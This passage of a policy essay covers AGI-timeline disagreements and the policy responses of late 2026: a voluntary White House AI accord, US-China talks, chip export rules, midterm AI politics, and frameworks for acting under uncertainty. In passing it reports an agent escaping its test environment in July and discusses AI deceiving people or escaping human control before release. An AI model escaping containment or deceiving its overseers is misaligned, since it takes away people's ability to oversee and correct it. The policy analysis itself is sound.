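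The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will keep its models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee review them by then. These deadlines are quick by government standards. The measures would help most with accidents like the one in July, when an agent escaped its test environment. They would help much less with a software intelligence explosion, because the danger would come from research that the accord leaves companies free to speed up.

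### Talking to China while restricting its chips

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to CBS News, the White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, but the American one has "SI Dialogue" where the Chinese one has "AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

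Earlier in the year, Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the United States and China would compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected Trump's next meeting with Xi to advance the dialogue.

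That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted an hour. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together so that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the day of the meeting, the two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

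These results are modest, and neither government has offered to slow down. They are also weak evidence of when either government expects AGI, because a warning channel is useful to a country whether it fears superintelligence next year or only a runaway hacking program.

The United States and China disagree openly about international rules. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could restrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation a year earlier, and Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. Each position suits the government that holds it, because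 common rules would restrict the United States, as the leader, more than China, and China would have a large part in writing rules made in Shanghai.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten chip controls, announcing a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. Yet the same week Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. He reportedly put off tougher limits so as not to "insult China" before his visit, while Bessent complained that the Commerce Department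 was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips.

Someone who expects AGI in 2027 could accept Trump's timetable for Blackwell, because the chips would arrive after the decisive period, but it should alarm someone who expects AGI in 2030. Nothing suggests that Trump chose the date with either forecast in mind. He seems to want to keep China as a customer while keeping it about a generation behind, which is a commercial strategy with some security limits.

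### What the midterm elections changed

Anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported in *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). None of these concerns depends on AGI, so the result doesn't show how near voters think it is.

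Two donor networks with opposite aims spent heavily on the election. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and has money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. That record is less impressive than it looks, because many of those candidates had safe seats. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes a race in which industry money failed to save a Republican senator in a strongly Republican state.

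By early December the election had changed expectations of Congress but had not changed any law. WilmerHale expects Democrats, who were already investigating chip sales to China, to question officials about them. The new majority may therefore push Trump towards Biden's chip policy, and it is also likely to resist his efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the leading federal bill on AI developers, has been rewriting it so that states could keep stronger rules, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

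Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants to ban superintelligence permanently. He called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But his ban has little chance before 2029, because it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chinese official documents mostly treat AI as a general-purpose technology, much as Ding does. The "AI Plus" initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI programme, aims to spread AI through industry, science, education and health care, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer reports. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that the country will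 "explore development paths" for it.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes three contests that Chinese companies care about more than AGI: getting more out of each chip, getting as many people as possible to use their models, and putting AI into phones, cars and robots. Most of China's leading models are free to download, and they have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face. Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

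There is also evidence on the other side. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, both talk about building AGI, and according to Transformer, so does Zhipu AI. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale. Chinese firms have also wanted advanced American chips badly enough to use them in other countries' data centres, a practice the November rule is meant to stop.

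Statements by the heads of Chinese laboratories deserve the same caution as Altman's, because ambitious claims attract staff and investors in China as well as in the United States. These statements also describe companies, not the state. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* opens by distinguishing companies from the state in the United States too, and describes the companies as racing.

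Chinese companies spend less on AI than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and flotation, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Brookings expects American spending on AI computing to pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. But Chinese companies also have less money and can't freely buy the best chips, so they might be unable to race to AGI rather than unwilling. China's emphasis on efficiency is ambiguous for the same reason. A country short of chips would work on efficiency whether it wanted AGI or cheap customer service, and DeepSeek's V3.2 came close to GPT-5 on hard reasoning problems while probably using much less computing power.

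China's five-year plan makes "embodied AI" a target industry, but its support for robotics is even harder to interpret. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think that AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If the Chinese government agreed with them, it would invest heavily in robotics as a route to AGI, and from outside this would look the same as an industrial policy for factories.

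When the United States allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. This is the best evidence that China isn't in a hurry. It counts heavily against a short race, because a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would have taken every chip it could get. But the limits fit a long race, since a government planning for 2035 or later might well turn some chips away to depend less on a rival.

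### What would tell the two apart

A few choices would make sense for a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first, but very little sense for one that mainly wants wide adoption.

| Sign of a state racing to AGI | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| It gathers computing power for one AGI project | No concerted move to do so | Rival companies own the largest data centres |
| It treats every advanced chip as precious | Limits imports of the H200 | Lets China buy the H200 but not newer chips |
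| It keeps its country's best models secret | Companies give most of them away | Companies keep most of them closed and sell access |
| Its plans make AGI the goal | One cautious phrase in the five-year plan | Dominance through the largest "ecosystem" |

Neither government is clearly racing to AGI by these signs. The American government comes closer, because it withholds the newest chips from China and lets its own companies race with few restrictions. These policies may create most of the dangers of a race, whatever the government's aim.

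The first sign is the most useful because a large project needs hundreds of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Taking chips from hospitals and factories and giving them to one or two laboratories would hurt adoption, so Beijing wouldn't do it if it cared mainly about adoption. The third sign is less reliable because a company that is behind can give its models away to take customers from the leader, and it might stop once it caught up.

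Neither would reveal a small secret programme or a change in government policy. Aschenbrenner's argument was always about such a change, and China could make one within months because it already has capable laboratories whose founders want to build AGI. American intelligence agencies would do better to watch for these changes than to argue about whether China is racing now.

### Who promotes the race, and what they have gained

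Transformer traces the race narrative in the United States to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

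| Who | What they argued | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead | Freedom from regulation |
| Palantir and Scale AI | The Pentagon must spend more on AI to counter China | Contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million |
| A website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for, 2024 | California's safety-testing bill would let China lead | Defeat of the bill |
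| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over China's | Faster data-centre building, government customers, looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology | Permission to sell chips abroad |

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in every proposal.

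It is hard to tell how much effect the argument had. Palantir might have won its contracts anyway because the Pentagon liked its software. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI also improved a great deal in those years. The clearest case is Trump's 2026 order, because he cited the US lead over China as his reason for rejecting the stricter draft.

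Anthropic and Nvidia both cite the race with China, Anthropic to support chip controls and Nvidia to oppose them. They can't both be right about what would help America win, so agreeing that there is a race settles very little about policy.

Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded two of the think tanks that the article says were behind Biden's chip policy. The article discloses these ties and criticises the funder's side as well as its opponents.

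Supporters of the race can reply that an argument may benefit the people who make it and still be right. Schmidt's investments don't show that a decisive lead is impossible, and starting a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, didn't make Aschenbrenner wrong. This reply is stronger when outsiders can check the premises. They can check how many chips China makes, but nobody in Altman's audience could easily check whether China had a secret AGI project, so his need for money was a good reason to doubt him.

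Talk of a race can do harm whatever the motives behind it. The Action Plan came out while Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, and a Chinese participant there pointed out that its first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. If Chinese officials conclude from such language that they must race, it will have helped cause the race it describes.

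### Who gains if AGI is far away

The same test applies to people who say that AGI is distant. If they are right, the case for cutting off China's chips is much weaker, and Nvidia can sell more of them. The case for strict safety testing is also much weaker, which suits investors in AI companies. Krishnan used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind the campaign against California's bill, and Sacks has invested in Meta, Amazon, Palantir and xAI. LeCun's company makes sense only if language models aren't enough. Chinese laboratories with too few chips have a reason to think that AGI needs something other than chips. Beijing also gains if Americans believe it isn't racing, since they may then relax their chip controls.

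Some companies gain from both claims. They can tell investors that AGI is close, to justify a new data centre, and tell legislators that their models are ordinary software that needs no special rules. Officials should be most suspicious of organisations that change their forecasts to suit their audience.

Both sides have financial motives, so motives don't favour either date overall. Krishnan's claim fails because of what models did in 2026, not because of his old job. The claim that China isn't racing is convincing so far mainly because China limited imports of the H200, which required a sacrifice that official statements from Beijing don't.

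### What foreign-policy experts expect

Foreign-policy experts are as divided as the governments they advise. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey of 350 of them on who would have the most advanced AI in 2035 and who would govern it. CFR didn't ask them when AGI would arrive, and they specialize in foreign policy rather than AI.

Respondents split most evenly over who would be able to build the most advanced systems. Forty-six percent expected only a few actors to be able to, while 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about five points either way, so the survey can't establish which view is more common. CFR thinks the first group expects scaling to keep working, which would keep AI expensive, and the second expects new ideas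 to make it cheap. But other beliefs could produce the same split. For example, someone might expect scaling to keep working and also expect spies and open models to spread the results.

American chip controls are based on the assumption that only a few groups will be able to build advanced AI. If dozens of groups can build it by 2035, keeping chips from one country will at most have delayed that country.

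| Expectation for 2035 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI governance will be fragmented | Over 80% |
| Non-state actors will gain leverage over states | 75% |
| A serious AI accident is the likeliest trigger for change | Over 70% |
| AI laboratories will be the most powerful non-state actors | Almost 70% |
| Rich countries or a few private actors will get most of the productivity gains | 68% |
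| Domestic regulators and courts will keep up with AI | 5% |

The respondents thought a binding agreement, if one came at all, would most likely be between the United States and China. The following months fit their expectations fairly well, as the incident channel and the White House accord both came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord is voluntary, and neither government has yet accepted a binding limit on what its companies may build.

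## Policy when nobody knows who is right

Governments have to make decisions about AI without knowing whether AGI will come in 2027 or 2050. Sometimes they don't need to know, because officials who disagree about the date can still choose the same policy.

### When the date matters

By one simple rule, a precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that AGI comes early, *L* is the loss that the precaution would avert in that case, and *C* is its cost. Suppose the loss is 20, in any unit. An official who gives early AGI a 10 percent chance expects a benefit of 2, and one who gives it 50 percent expects 10. Both should accept a measure that costs 1, but they will split over one that costs 5. That measure breaks even at a probability of 25 percent (5 ÷ 20), which lies between their estimates. Two officials at 30 and 90 percent are further apart, yet both should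 accept it.

The answer depends on the loss as much as on the probability. If the loss is 200, the same measure breaks even at a probability of 2.5 percent, and both original officials should pay for it. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a large enough catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Nobody has anything similar for AI catastrophes, so estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. They also doubt that anyone can measure the harm of restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others reasonably reject. These are good reasons to distrust precise answers. But an official who refuses to name a probability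 still has to accept or reject the measure, and the rule at least helps the official see the assumptions behind each choice.

The rule leaves out the harm a precaution might do if AGI comes late. Suppose a measure costs 1 and would do damage of 5 if AGI comes late, perhaps by driving small companies out of the market. The first official now expects 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 − 1 = −3.5, and the second expects 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 6.5, so they disagree about a measure that both would have accepted under the rule.

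It also leaves out rivals. If preparing for AGI with a crash programme prompts another country to start its own, AGI may come sooner as a result. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in an imminent transformation creates pressure to be first, and that pressure exists even if the belief is wrong.

Finally, some steps have permanent effects. A company can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and lifting chip controls won't make China dismantle the factories it built in response. Such steps should have to pass a stricter test, because better evidence will come too late to undo their effects.

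### What both sides support

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. It grew out of a workshop where members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

They agreed that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that whistleblowers need better legal protection. They also wanted governments to hire people who can follow the technology and watch for a secret intelligence explosion. At the time, all of them thought AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts earlier, so they may now think these measures are far from enough, but they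 would have no reason to oppose them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends similar measures, including incident reporting and model security. It looks for policies that would help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or becomes powerful enough to escape control. It gives less attention to a third possibility, that AI is mostly hype, in which case some of the money spent on these measures would be wasted.

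Security for model weights has broad support only up to a point. Protection against ordinary criminals is worth having whenever AGI comes, but whether to protect against the most capable states depends on the date, because that is much more expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company couldn't achieve that level of security within about two years without pausing development or doing something nearly as costly.

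Agreement hasn't produced much law. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan complained in May 2026 that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on auditing and transparency. The White House accord in September covered outside auditors, but only on a voluntary basis.

### Where the views conflict

| Measure | If AGI comes early | If AGI comes late | Who supports or opposes it |
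|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to evaluate AI | Finds dangerous abilities before release | Improves the testing of ordinary products | *AI 2027* authors, Narayanan and Kapoor support it |
| Incident reporting | Warns others when an agent escapes | Helps companies learn from failures | Federation of American Scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor support it |
| Basic security for model weights | Makes it harder to steal the lead | Protects trade secrets | Christiano, Aschenbrenner, Federation of American Scientists support it |
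| Defences against misuse | Limit the damage from new attacks | Also stop attackers who don't use AI | Kapoor and Narayanan support them |
| Chip controls | May keep a rival behind when it matters most | Give the rival time and a reason to make its own chips | Amodei supports them, Nvidia opposes them |
| Limits on open models | Slow the spread of dangerous abilities | Weaken competition and deny defenders good tools | Hendrycks and colleagues support them, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose them |
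| Crash programme to build AGI | May win a lead or provoke sabotage | Wastes money and may start a race | The U.S.-China Commission supports it, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose it |
| Pause | Gives researchers time to make AI safer | Delays benefits and uses up public support | Kokotajlo supports a slowdown, Erdil thinks it too early to pause |

Not every dispute in the lower half comes from disagreement about the date. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a crash programme because they expect rivals to sabotage it, and they would still expect that if AGI were a year away. People support chip controls for different reasons. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University, told Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little agreement" on what the controls are for. Unless officials settle on a purpose, they can't say whether a later date for AGI would be a reason to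 lift the controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work on whether to restrict AI to a few companies or encourage open models. Restriction might help contain a superintelligence, but it would leave everyone dependent on the same few models and vulnerable to their flaws, much as dependence on Windows once helped computer worms spread. Encouraging open models would reduce that dependence but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend cautiously encouraging open models for now and being ready to change course. But a government that changes course can stop only future releases, because people will keep the models they have already downloaded.

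### Planning for several futures

In RAND's April 2026 report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat forecasts as scenarios. They think governments should prepare for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to estimate how particular policies would change the outcome. A minister who knows only that AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by some date can't tell whether a proposed law would change that chance to 10 or 30 percent.

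One proposal is to tie different policies to different evidence. Security measures would respond to what models can do in the laboratory, and planners would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research and skills would continue whatever the forecast, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for displaced workers could wait until there are signs of lost jobs or falling wages, but governments would have to build the benefit and retraining systems beforehand.

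This is sensible, but it would help least under the shortest credible timelines, when the authors admit that many of their preparations might not be ready. They want clear triggers for reassessing policy but warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically, because experts will dispute what each milestone means. A government could therefore reassess its policy at each trigger without ever changing it.

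Events since the report came out give some reason to worry about that. It listed ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as tests on which AI was still well below expert level. By September, AI had scored above 90 percent on both. The White House accord came that month, but only after the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown.

### Commitments triggered by what AI can do

Karnofsky had proposed a firmer version in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under it, if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, its developer must have particular protections in place. His example is AI that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Developers whose models can't do this avoid the expense of those protections. Later that year, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he suggested six abilities that might justify such commitments.

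The attraction is that nobody pays until the danger appears. The table again uses the measure that costs 5 and averts a loss of 20, assuming no false alarms.

| Policy | Expected gain at a 10% chance of early AGI | Expected gain at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | −3 | 5 |
| Pay only after a warning that always comes in time | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Pay only after a warning that comes in time half the time | 0.75 | 3.75 |

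With a perfect warning, the expected gain is *p* × (*L* − *C*), which is positive at any probability above zero, so both officials should sign the commitment. If the warning may come too late, the official who puts the probability at 50 percent should wait only if the chance of a timely warning is above two-thirds, so the officials' disagreement shifts from the date to how good the tests are.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the tests aren't good enough yet. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the space between the two a "grey zone". A company that stops there may seem to be raising a false alarm,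 but if it waits for proof of danger, it may stop too late.

Karnofsky thinks the commitments did some good because they pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. But the next level of protection could have required a pause of years, and he says this put pressure on the company's assessments of its own risks. The new policy drops the old one's implication that Anthropic would stop even if its competitors didn't. Critics can fairly object that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it as it becomes harder to keep. Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed for revision if competitors made no similar commitments. A law could bind every company, but regulators would face the same grey zone.

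People may also get used to each new ability. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI behaved deceptively. It argues that companies should pause now because models have met or nearly met such conditions. This argument relies on a guess about what people would have promised, and some early warning signs may turn out to matter less than people feared. Still, it is a good reason to write the conditions down in advance.

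Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests one such condition, that AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. The closest existing measure is Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads. But Anthropic's own models produce that figure, so a government using this trigger would first need its own measure.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

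Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the most advanced models will probably keep needing huge data centres, which governments can monitor. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so trying to keep a dangerous ability from criminals permanently would become more intrusive and less effective over time.

She would instead use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

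Toner would lengthen the buffer by having companies delay open versions of their best models and having researchers give earlier warning of an ability, for example by testing how much AI helps novices with dangerous biology. Earlier warning may matter more. If publicly available models are four months behind the best and a hospital needs a year to install new defences, it has to start eight months before the ability first appears. To do that, it needs forecasts of particular abilities much more than a date for AGI.

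Toner doesn't claim this will always work. A new technique could suddenly make publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Very fast progress could bring several threats at once, and in that case she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also doesn't expect adaptation to help much if AI escapes human control, which could happen inside a laboratory before anyone else has access to the model.

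### Whether to wait for agreement

Sarma and colleagues think governments shouldn't wait for experts to agree, because the disagreement may last until events settle it. Waiting would also leave governments less prepared if AGI comes early. For example, a government that needs three years to build a good testing agency, and waits until 2029 for experts to agree, wouldn't have the agency until 2032. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants policymakers to ask, for any proposal, whether the evidence is likely to arrive in time for them to change course.

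Some opportunities also disappear early. Forethought points out that the United States and China could agree now that whoever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the gains to a one-in-five chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

Opponents of emergency policy argue that it is hard to undo if it was built on a wrong forecast. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that governments which take emergency powers over AI will want similar powers over the next technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. An official acting alone under emergency powers might have imposed the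 first draft. Sarma and colleagues add that costly rules favour large companies over start-ups, and that the large companies may then lobby to keep the rules.

Governments should start now on things that take years to build but are easy to scale back, such as testing agencies and reporting systems, because the argument against waiting is strongest there. The argument against emergency policy is strongest for restrictions that a president can impose in a day. For those, legislators could agree on the trigger, the limits of the power and the expiry date while they still have time to debate them. The July "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for something similar. But a government with such powers ready may use them too easily, and an expiry date can't reverse what a rival has done in the meantime.
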